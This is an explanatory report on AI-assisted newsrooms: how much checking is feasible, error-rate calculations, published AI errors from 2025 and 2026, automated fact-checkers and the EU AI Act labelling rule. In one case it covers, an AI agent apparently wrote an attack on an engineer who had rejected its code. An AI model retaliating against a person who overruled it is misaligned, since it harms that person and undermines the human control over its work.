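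The checking often falls to editors who were already busy. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI governance at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, said its middle managers were "super packed" with daily work when she had to ask them to take this on as well. When editors are that busy, the slower checks are the easiest to skip. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television said it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets".

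The business site Quartz is an example of how far output can exceed the capacity to check it. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one byline on 8 October 2026. He estimated that the reporter produced about 20,000 words a day, on subjects from dog breeds and cybersecurity to AI drug research. Most of the site's AI-assisted content appears to be rewritten from other sources. Waugh inferred the heavy use of AI, and other people may have helped to check the articles.

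If one person did all the work in eight hours, each article got about nine minutes, including finding the source, producing the text and publishing it. Reading the day's output once at 240 words a minute would take about 83 minutes, so reading for sense is feasible. But if comparing each article with its sources took another ten minutes, the comparisons alone would take eight hours and 40 minutes, leaving no time to phone anyone.

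In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft medical note, so an allowance of ten minutes is not excessive. At 4.5 minutes each, 200 drafts would occupy one person for 15 hours. A newsroom with that many drafts needs to employ more checkers, produce fewer drafts, or check some of them less thoroughly. Fjell-Ljom's editors base this choice partly on the consequences of an error, and a person has the final say wherever a task requires journalistic judgement or an error could do serious harm.

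### From missed errors to published errors

A simple formula connects the quality of the model, the amount of text and the quality of the checking:

published errors = items × error rate × share missed.

Here the error rate is the proportion of drafts that contain an error before review, and each faulty draft counts once. Suppose a newsroom produces 200 items a day, 2% of them contain an error, and the checkers miss 10% of those. The result is

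200 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.4 a day,

or about 146 a year. The 2% and 10% are assumptions. The 200 is roughly the number of new articles a day at VG, Norway's largest newspaper, where AI suggests headlines and other details and a second model checks them before a journalist does. If the checkers missed half of the faulty items, the newsroom would publish two a day, or 730 a year.

The formula also shows why a better model may help less than expected. If the model's error rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, but checkers missed 30% of the errors because they had become rare, the newsroom would publish 200 × 0.005 × 0.30 = 0.3 errors a day. That is three quarters as many as before, although the model would make only a quarter as many. Nobody knows whether attention would fall that much, so a newsroom would have to measure it.

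One figure for the share missed can also hide the errors that a check cannot find. Take the same four faulty drafts a day, but suppose that two contain unsupported additions, one repeats a wrong or outdated source, and one misleads through omission or lost attribution. Checkers who only compare drafts with sources might miss 10% of the additions, all of the source errors and 30% of the misleading drafts:

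(2 × 0.10) + (1 × 1.00) + (1 × 0.30) = 1.5 a day.

That is almost 550 a year, and two thirds of them come from sources that were wrong or out of date.

A second checker may not catch most of the errors that the first one misses. If the reporter and the editor each missed 10% of errors independently, only 1% would get past both. But they usually look at the same text and the same source, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. If the press release gives a wrong date, both may miss it every time.

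A newsroom can estimate the share of errors its checkers miss by putting known errors into some drafts and counting how many remain at sign-off. It has to block those drafts from publication. If checkers miss 3 of 30 planted errors, the estimate is 10%, but with so few errors the true share could plausibly be between about 2% and 27%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because a test using only invented details, such as a lorry that was never there, would not show how often checkers miss lost attribution. Telling checkers afterwards what they missed may also improve their checking, because it gives them some of the feedback that helped in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

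### What a clean record can show

Bergens Tidende says that, as far as it knows, it has never published a critical mistake in its AI-written short versions. A short calculation shows how much evidence this record provides.

Let *p* be the chance that a published item contains a critical error. If items are independent, the chance that *n* items contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

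(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, the left-hand side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, where *e* is about 2.718. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* ≈ 3 and

upper limit with 95% confidence ≈ 3 / n.

After 3,000 items without an error, which would take Bergens Tidende roughly six months at 17 items a day, the limit is about 0.1%.

This holds only if somebody would have noticed every error. If people notice and report only a fraction *d* of them, the limit becomes 3 / (n × d). With 3,000 items and one critical error in ten reported, it rises from 0.1% back to 1%. At 17 items a day, a clean record would then be compatible with a critical error about every six days. There is no sign that Bergens Tidende makes so many, but the absence of complaints could not rule it out.

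The share of errors that are discovered also depends on the type of error. Readers are likely to notice a summary that wrongly says a famous footballer has been shot, as one in VG did in 2023. They are much less likely to report a summary that drops the attribution from a politician's opinion, because they would need to know who said it.

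## What went wrong where an editor had a chance to check?

In 2025 and 2026, several news organisations published false statements in AI-written text that a staff member had read or could have read. In most of these cases, staff could have found the correct information with one click or one phone call.

### Rewrites of a paper's own articles

In January 2025 the Idaho Statesman, a daily in Boise, reported that Clairvoyant Brewing Company planned to close, and in February that the brewery had made a deal with its building's owner and would stay open. In June it published an AI-compiled list that described the brewery as closing. According to The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, the tool that compiled the list summarises the newsroom's published articles in a single item and links back to them. The source portal was therefore the paper's own articles.

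The tool probably drew on the January article and missed the one from February. Editors usually review these lists, but the reporters whose work goes into them usually don't see them before publication. An editor who opened the January article would have found that it supported the sentence, but the reporter who covered the change of plan could have caught the error from memory.

Mike Edmondson, a co-owner, said that sales had since fallen by 20% to 50%, depending on the month, and that people still called every week to ask whether the brewery was open. Some of the drop may have come from the brewery's own closing announcement in January. Michael Lycklama, who chairs the newsroom's union, says in Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho Statesman newsroom strikes against 'unfair wages,' 'AI slop'* (2026) that the paper's owner, McClatchy, deleted the story and issued no correction.

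Union members who checked dozens of these lists at McClatchy papers found errors in many of them. One list confused Point Ruston, a waterfront development, with the city of Ruston. Others credited the Tri-City Herald with promotional guides from local organisations. The union was negotiating with McClatchy over AI at the time, so it had a reason to look for faults, and its counts are too vague to give an error rate. In September 2026 McClatchy laid off ten journalists and three editors at the Statesman, according to Boise State Public Radio's *McClatchy lays off more than half of Idaho Statesman newsroom* (2026). Lycklama said nine people would remain, so fewer staff might remember what the paper reported four months ago.

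The Sacramento Bee, also a McClatchy paper, had stricter controls. Its "content scaling agent" rewrites a published story for a different audience, such as parents. The tool runs on Anthropic's model Claude, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. Ariane Lange, vice-chair of the paper's union, told CapRadio (2026) that it is "sandboxed", meaning it is supposed to draw only on the article it is given. The Bee requires an editor to edit every story, and McClatchy has the original reporters review the new version.

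In April 2026 the Bee used the tool for an article about sexual assault allegations against then-congressman Eric Swalwell. One sentence conflated the experiences of different women. The original reporters had reviewed the article and missed the error, according to Setty (2026), in *Erroneous AI*, for the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). When somebody noticed it, the paper removed the sentence without publishing a correction.

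McClatchy disputes that the sentence was wrong. Greg Farmer, its head of local news, said the reviewers had confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor later found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made one statement. Whether the sentence was wrong or only unclear, a reader could have attributed one woman's words to another.

McClatchy had told the union that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". A model can mix up two speakers without adding a new detail, and a reporter who knows all four accounts will find every detail familiar. That may be why knowing the story did not help here. Setty suggests that the extra work of checking the rewrites is another reason. Lange, too, expects editors to be "even more swamped". More than 30 of the Bee's 40 journalists have withheld their bylines from the tool's stories.

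A byline does not prove that the named reporter checked the text. Cleveland.com's editor had said that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft. In September 2026 the site published a story under Kaitlin Durbin's name while she was on her honeymoon, and she said she had not written or reviewed a word of it. Tobitt reports that the site changed the byline to its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools, and said it had added her name in error. Someone else may have reviewed the story.

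The American news site The Daily Beast tried AI for 150-word summaries of news stories, known as "cheats" (Arana, 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*). The trial had guardrails, but an error got through, even though an editor could compare 150 words with the original story in a few minutes.

### Quotations nobody said

On 14 April 2026 The New York Times published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as a quotation. According to the article, Poilievre said in a March speech that politicians who had left his party for the governing Liberals should resign and stand in by-elections "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left".

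Explaining the error to the Canadian magazine The Walrus, a Times spokesperson said the paper's Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech along with what it presented as transcribed quotations, so she had a source to check the quotations against. The spokesperson did not answer when asked which tool it was (Cyca, 2026, *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*).

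The day after publication, a reader called Iris wrote to Stevis-Gridneff on the social network Bluesky, saying she had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and could not find the remark. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days later, and explained that the reporter was not a regular Bluesky user. By then the quotation had also appeared in print, on page A7, as Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes.

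The paper replaced the remark with a real one from an April speech, in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, adds that he did not call anyone a turncoat in that speech and that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. The paper's rules require that AI use begin with facts its journalists have vetted and that editors review the result. An editor who asked only whether the original remark sounded like Poilievre would probably have approved it, since it summarized his views.

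On 13 February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published a story containing invented quotations. The story was about an AI agent that had apparently written an attack on an engineer, Scott Shambaugh, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words attributed to him. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site took the story down two days later and replaced it with an apology.

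Benj Edwards, one of the two authors, took full responsibility. In a statement quoted by Aftermath, he said he had been working from bed with a fever and very little sleep, and that his co-author had no part in the error. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) says a check of recent work found no other problems. The site already banned AI-generated material unless it was labelled and used for demonstration, but this did not prevent the mistake. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed that Ars Technica later dismissed Edwards.

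According to The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer*, Shambaugh had unintentionally blocked ChatGPT from his blog, so the model most likely made up the quotations from the prompt and the web address. This is an inference, but even if the model did have the text and reworded it, somebody still needed to open the blog and search for the quotations.

### Text from outside the newsroom

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed "Heat Index", a summer supplement of more than 60 pages. Its reading list recommended *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir. Both novelists are real, but they did not write these books. More than half of the books on the list did not exist, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

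The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to help with his research and did not check the results. He was a freelancer for King Features, the Hearst subsidiary that licensed the supplement to newspapers. Victor Lim of Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody there had reviewed the supplement, and that the company had not reviewed bought-in supplements in the past. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which also ran the supplement, reported that an article about hammocks in the supplement included journal references that appeared to be fictitious or could not be verified.

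Buscaglia told NPR that newspapers trust the content they buy to be accurate (*How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*). Because of this trust, a single unchecked text reached a "handful" of publications. Readers exposed the list after someone posted a photograph of it online. The Sun-Times removed the supplement from its electronic edition, and Kennedy (2025), in *That AI-generated list of fake books was published by a Hearst subsidiary*, reports that the paper promised greater transparency. Its chief executive said the paper should have told readers that the section came from outside the newsroom, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*. King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia, saying he had not disclosed his use of AI.

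In 2025 the magazine Wired, which has fact-checkers, published a story by a supposed freelancer, "Margaux Blanchard". In a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *Faux Boeuf Delivers Zero Calories Plus a Non-Human Toxin* (2025), Wired admitted that the story had not gone through a proper fact-check or an edit by a more senior editor. Tobitt reports that an invoice in a different name gave the writer away. Business Insider removed two essays under the same byline.

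### What would probably have stopped each error

The last column of this table is inference. Nobody reran these cases with a different control.

| Case | What the model could draw on | Human review | What would probably have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho Statesman, brewery | The paper's own articles | Editors usually review such lists; the original reporters usually don't | An expiry date on the January article, or a check by the reporter who wrote the February one |
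| Sacramento Bee, accusers | One article, according to the union | The original reporters read it and missed the problem | Checking who made each statement against the original article |
| New York Times, Poilievre | The web | The reporter did not check the quotation | Watching the linked video |
| Ars Technica, Shambaugh | Probably not the blog it was supposed to quote | Nobody caught the invented quotations | Searching the blog for them |
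| Chicago Sun-Times, books | Unknown | Nobody at the paper's owner read the supplement | Looking up the titles |
| Wired, fake freelancer | Unknown | No proper fact-check or senior edit | The usual fact-check, and confirming the writer's identity |

The Times and Ars Technica cases had no effective source restriction, and both articles reached readers without a successful check against the speech or the blog. Wired and the Sun-Times skipped part or all of the review, and because their text came from outside, they could not control what a model was able to read.

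At the two McClatchy papers, restricting the model to approved articles did not prevent the errors, though there is no sign that it used anything else. It reported old news as current in one case and apparently confused several people's accounts in the other. Blocking its access to every other document would not have helped.

A tighter restriction might not have prevented the Times's error either, because the tool had found a relevant video. It would have helped more with a book review the paper published in February 2026. The freelancer Alex Preston had used an AI tool that, according to The Decoder, went online and took passages from a Guardian review of the same novel. A reader noticed the overlap, and the Times stopped working with him. If the tool had been limited to Preston's draft and the novel, it could not have looked up the other review.

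### Why a list of mistakes gives no error rate

These cases show some ways checking can fail, but not how often it does, because they include only errors that somebody found and made public. Some errors were easier to detect than others. Anyone can look up Poilievre's speeches, Shambaugh knew what he had said, and readers could search for a novel by a famous author, but only a few people could tell which anonymous witness said what in the Swalwell story.

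Sometimes the publisher of the original article finds the mistake. In December 2025 the trade publication American Craft Beer misread an article in The San Francisco Standard and wrongly reported that Anchor Brewing was leaving San Francisco. After the Standard asked the brewery's owner and American Craft Beer about the report, the trade publication's editor-in-chief apologised and blamed his use of ChatGPT (SFist, 2025). An error about a business that no other newspaper follows could stay up for years.

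Counting published corrections would also miss some known cases. The Sacramento Bee removed its disputed line without a correction, and the union says the Statesman simply deleted the brewery story. CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reports that the company declined to set a policy on correcting erroneous AI-created work.

Tobitt's list of AI scandals, which readers are asked to help complete, also includes articles with no known factual error. In August 2026 the Financial Times added a notice to a Harvard professor's column because he had broken the paper's rules by using AI to condense it. The same month, The Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. Both entries concern disclosure and permission, so counting them as false stories would inflate the total.

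The cause of an error can also remain in dispute. Semafor's *Writer of media newsletter recapping media newsletters suspended after errors* describes invented and misattributed quotations in One Sheet, a newsletter from the news site Mediaite. The newsletter's author, Colby Hall, said he used AI in a "limited way" and had entered his own misinterpretation into his notes. Mediaite suspended him pending an investigation. People also produce invented quotations, even though these look like typical AI errors.

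Even a complete list of errors would not give an error rate without a count of the items published. Suppose one newsroom publishes 500 AI-assisted items a year, 10 of them with errors, and another publishes 50,000, 50 of them with errors. If outsiders discover one error in five, a list will include two cases from the first newsroom and ten from the second, even though an item from the first is 20 times as likely to contain an error. In May 2025 KVIA, a television station in Texas, carried a round-up that called AI news errors rare. That may be true, but a few well-known failures are not enough to establish it.

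### How often human-written news is wrong

A newsroom that stopped using language models would still publish errors. Cyca recalls that the Times has called Vancouver Island "Victoria Island" at least three times, and that a story she edited gave the wrong size for a protected area because the official press release was wrong.

The best-known large study of newspaper errors is *Accuracy Matters* (2005) by Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon. He asked 4,800 people cited as sources in 14 American newspapers about errors in those stories. They found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories, a figure that includes both factual mistakes and complaints about matters of judgement, such as misleading emphasis.

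People who appear in a story know things about it that no editor could check from a desk, so asking them is a good way to find errors. But they also care how the story portrays them, and may call an unwelcome description an error. The study is more than 20 years old, and most of the newspapers it covers had larger staffs then, so the current error rate could be higher or lower.

Maier's 61% is the share of stories with at least one error. To get a rough rate per statement, suppose that a story contains 30 statements that a source could dispute, and that errors are independent. If *q* is the chance that a statement is wrong, then

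(1 − q)³⁰ = 0.39, so q ≈ 0.03.

If we assume 30 statements per story, about 3% of statements would be wrong according to the people cited. Fewer statements per story would give a higher rate. A newsroom that uses its own archive as the source portal should expect the archive to contain some of these errors before a model writes anything.

In a study of ten newspapers, *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), Maier found that fewer than 2% of the stories with factual errors led to a published correction. If newsrooms correct AI-assisted stories as rarely, the known errors are a small part of the total. But AI-assisted stories may be corrected more often, because readers and rival newsrooms now search for AI mistakes.

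Maier's 61% and the 45% of chatbot answers with a significant problem in the EBU and BBC study measure different things, so the lower figure does not show that chatbots are more accurate than reporters. Maier's respondents counted errors of any size in whole newspaper stories about events they knew first-hand, whereas the broadcasters' journalists judged short answers and counted only significant problems, including poor sourcing. A fair comparison would take AI-assisted and handwritten stories of the same type from one newsroom, send both to the people they cite, and ask the same questions without revealing which stories were AI-assisted.

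## Do automated checks make human review safer?

In several of the cases above, comparing one sentence with one source would have caught the error. Software can make that comparison for every sentence before an editor opens the draft, and it works as thoroughly on the fiftieth bulletin as on the first. But it misses some errors, and an editor who knows it has run may read less closely.

### Three designs

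The most flexible design uses a second model to compare each claim with the source. *HalluScan* (2026), which compares ways of detecting hallucinations, describes a typical version:

1. The second model splits the draft into single claims. "The bridge closed on Monday after a lorry struck it" contains two, the day and the cause.
2. It decides whether the supplied material supports each claim.
3. Software divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims to get a faithfulness score.

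The newsroom then has to decide which scores are too low. If the invented lorry is the only unsupported claim among 20, the draft still scores 0.95, so showing the editor each unsupported claim is safer than relying on the score. *HalluScan* also tells the model to use its general knowledge. In a newsroom that restricts its sources, this would let through true details that no approved source contains.

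Exact matching needs no language model. Software extracts the names, numbers and quotations from the draft, converts them to a common form so that "14 May" matches "May 14", and searches for each in the source. It flags whatever it cannot find. The result is the same every time, and the editor can see why each item was flagged. The method suits quotations best, because they should match word for word. It would have flagged every quotation in Fjell-Ljom's summary of the minutes, because the minutes contained no quotations.

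But matching words does not check how they are related. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Philips sells more than 250,000 units on Amazon, and the police investigate Philips but let it continue operating. A faulty summary says the police investigated Amazon and ordered it to stop. Both "Amazon" and "police" appear in the source, so a rule that matched names and numbers would accept them. It would also miss the lorry, which is neither a name nor a number, and would raise a false alarm if a draft rounded 41 sheriff's cruisers to "about 40".

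A third option is to require each sentence to link to a source passage and have software reject any sentence whose link is missing or invalid. Working links do not prevent hallucinations, however, and GPT-OSS produced many in a run where every citation worked.

Links can also help editors find omissions if the software lists the source passages that the draft doesn't cite. For Mill Bridge, the list would include the access for pedestrians and cyclists. It would also include much of the rest of the release, so the editor would have to pick out what matters.

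The table shows what each design could detect, judging by how it works.

| Error in the draft | Second model | Exact matching | Required links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry that no source mentions | Yes, if it judges the claim correctly | No | Only if the drafting model attaches no valid link |
| An invented quotation or changed figure | Yes, if it judges the claim correctly | Yes, unless the same figure appears elsewhere in the source | No, but the editor can compare the passage |
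| An opinion stated as fact | Yes, if the prompt asks who made each claim | No | No, but the passage may show the speaker |
| A misleading omission | Only if it also compares the source with the draft | No | Only through a list of unused passages |
| A wrong or outdated source | No, unless the source has an expiry time | No | No |

### How well models detect unsupported statements

Peisakhovsky and colleagues built a test from 1,405 summaries and asked four large models to describe each unsupported statement. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.67. This score combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of errors the model finds:

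F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A score of 0.67 could mean, for instance, that a third of the flags were false alarms and the model missed a third of the errors. The test included GPT-4o and other models that companies have since replaced, so newer models may do better.

The models often flagged details that a summary left out, although the prompt told them to check only what the summary contained. They also approved correct facts that were absent from the source, because these facts matched what they had learned in training. This is a particular problem when one model checks another's draft. If the drafting model adds a footballer's first name from its training, the checking model may have learned the same name and accept it.

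In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash an easier task, which was to judge, with little or no reasoning, whether a news summary contained anything unsupported. The models agreed with existing human labels for 86% to 89% of summaries in two collections. But in the larger collection, people had found hallucinations in only 18.4% of the 1,600 summaries, so a program that approved every summary would have agreed with them 81.6% of the time.

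For *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labelled 492 sentences without seeing the models' judgements. The most accurate model disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the least accurate on up to 29%. Some of these disagreements may have come from the person's mistakes. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which used hotel descriptions and reviews, found that some models flag too many errors and others too few. A newsroom therefore has to test the model it chooses.

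Even a fairly accurate checker can raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, and a model misjudges 10% of the unsupported sentences and 10% of the supported ones. It flags 18 of the 20 unsupported sentences, but also 98 of the 980 supported ones. Only 16% of its flags are correct, so an editor may start to dismiss them without checking the sentences.

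### Searching beyond the source

Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, describe a system that checks news summaries against outside sources as well as the original article. One model, Qwen-Plus, extracts up to ten claims from a summary. For each claim, software collects the beginning of the original article, up to three Wikipedia introductions and up to five web search results. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat then rate from 0 to 1 how strongly this material contradicts the claim. If their average rating for any claim is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus rewrites the faulty words, and the process repeats up to three times.

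Xie and Ni tested this on 100 news summaries, of which 43 were faithful to their articles and 57 contained small planted errors, such as a changed name or date. Qwen-Plus corrected the summaries and also scored them for factuality, both before and after correction. The score for all 100 summaries rose from 81 to 82 out of 100, and the score for the 57 faulty ones rose from 67 to 69.

A model not used for the corrections measured agreement with the correct summaries. The faulty summaries improved from 21 to 25, while the faithful ones scored 84. If a full repair raises a summary from about 21 to about 84, the system repaired only three or four of the 57. When Llama 3.3 replaced Qwen-Plus, the system made no changes. With either model it left the faithful summaries alone, but a system that changes so little would probably do that anyway.

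Xie and Ni also claim a 22-point lead over a rival method, which scored 60. They took that score from an earlier paper and did not run the rival method. Making no corrections scored 81, so the lead over the rival method is not evidence that their corrections work.

Three evaluators gave a more favourable result. They compared 50 summaries before and after correction, and the average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. The corrections alone could not explain this rise of 0.36 if only one or two summaries had changed, because moving two summaries from the lowest rating to the highest would raise the average by just 0.16.

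The experiment is therefore weak evidence that wider searches improve news summaries. It did not test whether such searches catch mistakes in a source, because every planted error differed from an article that the test treated as correct.

### VG's rejection rate

At the Norwegian newspaper VG, the second model checks headline suggestions and other details, but not the articles themselves. According to Trattner, it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts in October 2026, across all the newsrooms that use the system.

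The figure shows that the second model intervenes often. It is not an error rate, because the model may reject good suggestions and accept faulty ones. Nor is it a detection rate, the share of faulty suggestions that the model rejects. If *e* is the share of attempts that are faulty, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of good attempts that the model rejects by mistake, then

rejection rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

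Very different systems can have the same rejection rate. Suppose the second model rejects 100 of 600 attempts in each of two newsrooms. In one, 110 attempts are faulty (an error rate of 18%), and the model rejects 95 of them (a detection rate of 86%) along with 5 good ones, so 15 faulty suggestions reach the journalists. In the other, only 40 attempts are faulty (about 7%), but the model rejects 10 of them (25%) along with 90 good ones, so 30 faulty suggestions reach the journalists.

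An editor could tell these cases apart by judging a random sample of accepted and rejected attempts without knowing which were accepted. She should also separate false statements from style faults, because a model may reject a headline for being too long.

### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose a model misses 20% of errors and a person misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

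0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2%.

But some errors are hard for both to see. If the person misses half of the errors that the model missed, the result is

0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%.

Both results are possible if the person misses 10% of all errors. Suppose the model misses 20 of 100 errors. In the second case, the person misses 10 of those 20. If her overall rate is still 10%, she misses none of the other 80. She would have caught everything the model caught, so the model saves her time but prevents no published errors.

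The test by Atasoy and colleagues shows that two checks can miss many of the same errors, although both checks were models. In the smaller collection, people had found hallucinations in 122 of 235 summaries. The published percentages imply that GPT-5 Mini missed 22 of these and Gemini missed 13. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed about two of the same summaries. They missed the same 11, half of all those GPT-5 Mini missed.

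Some of the human labels were probably wrong, which exaggerates the overlap between the two models' misses. After two reviewers re-examined the disputed summaries, the total with hallucinations was 132, and both models had missed the same five. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about one. An editor's misses may overlap less with a model's than two models' misses do with each other, particularly if she knows the story.

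### Does a machine check make the editor less careful?

Newsrooms that use automated checks usually have a person do the final review. VG explains on OpenAI Academy, OpenAI's training site, that a journalist reviews every suggestion from its Buddy Reader tool. The journalist may read more or less closely depending on what the software has already done.

An automated check can make review less safe if the editor becomes too careless when using it. An editor working alone might miss 10% of errors. If a model first catches 80%, leaving 20% for her to find, she can miss half of those and the two together will do as badly as she did alone. If she misses 60% of them, 12% of the original errors get through, and the newsroom would have been better off without the model.

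Some evidence suggests that a model's flags help people find errors. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues prepared their test, they told a model to flag possible errors generously, then judged its suggestions themselves. This raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that people had earlier labelled as consistent with their sources, 128 contained an inconsistency. But these reviewers were researchers looking for errors, and they were not working to a news deadline.

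A model's explanation can also influence the reviewer. Atasoy and another member of the team re-examined summaries where the models and the human labels disagreed, and they could read the models' reasons. Where both models disagreed with the label, the two reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. The models may have been right, but nobody judged the same summaries without seeing the reasons, so the results cannot show how much the reasons influenced the reviewers.

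Neither study measured the most worrying case, an error in a sentence that the software did not flag. Research on automation bias suggests that people would miss more of these errors if they trusted the software, but it does not show how many more. A newsroom could find out by planting the same errors in two sets of drafts and marking only one set as having passed an automated check. If editors miss more errors in the marked set, the newsroom could hide the software's results until editors have recorded their own findings. Editors would then have to read the whole draft first, which would reduce the time the software saves.

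### Checking many texts together

An editor can also check a random sample after publication. This is too late to prevent errors in those items, but it reveals errors that both the software and the human reviewer missed. If she checks 300 items against the facts and finds errors in six, the estimated error rate is 2%, and the true rate is plausibly between about 0.7% and 4.3%. At ten minutes an item, this would take 50 hours, so a small newsroom might spread it over several months.

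With large samples, the editor can also test for a slant. Suppose 70 of 100 AI-assisted stories about the council lead with the council's view, compared with 50 of 100 similar stories that reporters wrote. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The editor could then look at the prompt, the choice of sources and the kinds of stories that reporters give the model. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, told the Reuters Institute that people will increasingly need to watch for patterns across a system's output as generative AI improves.

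Scroll's News Atom could make such audits easier, because it stores information about each sentence separately. Raghu (2025) specifies 15 fields, including the attribution as printed, whether the sentence contains a direct quotation, and whether it is active, superseded, retracted or a draft. When a new version replaces a sentence, the old one automatically becomes "superseded".

These labels could help with attribution drift, which exact matching misses. The station could label Councillor Dane's remark an "allegation" and store her name with it, and software could block any draft that used the remark without the name. But one of Raghu's examples labels a police denial an "observed fact", presumably because the police did issue it. A program that selected observed facts and ignored the attribution could present what the police said as true.

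A language model assigns the labels and a journalist can correct them, but a newsroom may mark human review as "not required". A wrong label could then cause errors in every later check that uses it. Raghu had tested the system only in English, and in the Reuters Institute's *Introducing the News Atom* she calls it an attempt by a journalist, not a final specification. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, is now exploring with her whether it could become one.

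The News Atom also records which model labelled a sentence, who reviewed it, when, and what the reviewer changed. Such a log would help with the dispute at Cleveland.com over how thoroughly staff review AI drafts. If a reviewer approved 2,000 sentences without changes, an editor could plant a few errors to find out whether the labels were correct or the reviewer was not reading them.

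## What does a human sign-off mean in law and for readers?

When the duty editor signs off the Mill Bridge item, the station knows whom to ask if it turns out to be wrong. Media rules, contracts and, since August 2026, an EU law determine who has to correct the item, who can complain about it, and whether the audience must learn that a language model wrote it. The editor's name in a log does not settle these questions, but under the EU law human review can make a label unnecessary.

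### The EU's labelling duty

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to text that an organisation generates or alters with AI and publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation must disclose the use of AI unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions must hold, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), so disclosure is still required if somebody checked the article but nobody holds editorial responsibility, or if a responsible publisher released it without review or editorial control. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

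"Public interest" covers politics, public services, health and safety, including at local level. The Commission's examples include an AI-generated summary, on a newspaper's website, of a human-written article about a town council's decision, which is similar to the Mill Bridge item. A summary that a chatbot writes for a single user does not count as published, so a newspaper's chatbot could answer questions about the bridge without triggering this duty. Under a separate rule, the chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

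In July 2026 the EU postponed several duties in the AI Act, but the amending law, published on the EU's official legal website, EUR-Lex, keeps Article 50(4)'s original date of 2 August 2026. The only delay to Article 50 gives providers of generative AI systems already on the market by that date until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that publishers do not have to label text generated before 2 August. A newsroom that wants to keep AI-written articles out of its approved sources cannot rely on labels, because neither these older articles nor human-reviewed ones need them. Machine-readable marks won't fully solve this either, because watermarks (hidden patterns in the wording) are often unreliable in text shorter than about 200 tokens. A three-sentence radio item is well below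 that length.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of an organisation's worldwide annual turnover. The offence under this article is a missing label, so a false story complies if it is labelled properly, or if an editor reviewed it and the publisher takes responsibility for it.

### What counts as review

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must include fact-checking. Editorial control means that an editor or another responsible body has and uses the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting the grammar, having a written policy, running an automated check or giving cursory approval is not enough.

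By this standard, the second model that VG uses to reject headlines could not replace a journalist. If one person checked every article on the website Grupo Fórmula plans, they would have eighteen seconds for each, which would hardly be enough for a fact-check.

It is harder to say whether comparing a draft with its source is enough. The guidelines require a check of the content's accuracy and mention the trustworthiness of sources as part of editorial control, but they do not say when an editor has to look beyond a press release. If the duty editor compares every sentence about Mill Bridge with the release, she has plainly examined the substance, but she will still approve the wrong date, 14 May, because the release contains the same mistake. The station could reasonably claim the exception and run the report without a label, even though the date is false.

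The guidelines are stricter about changes after sign-off. If AI substantively changes a text after an editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies. A newsroom whose software shortens approved stories for an app or rewrites them for another audience would therefore need to review or label each new version, even if a person wrote and checked the original.

### Who is responsible, and what they must record

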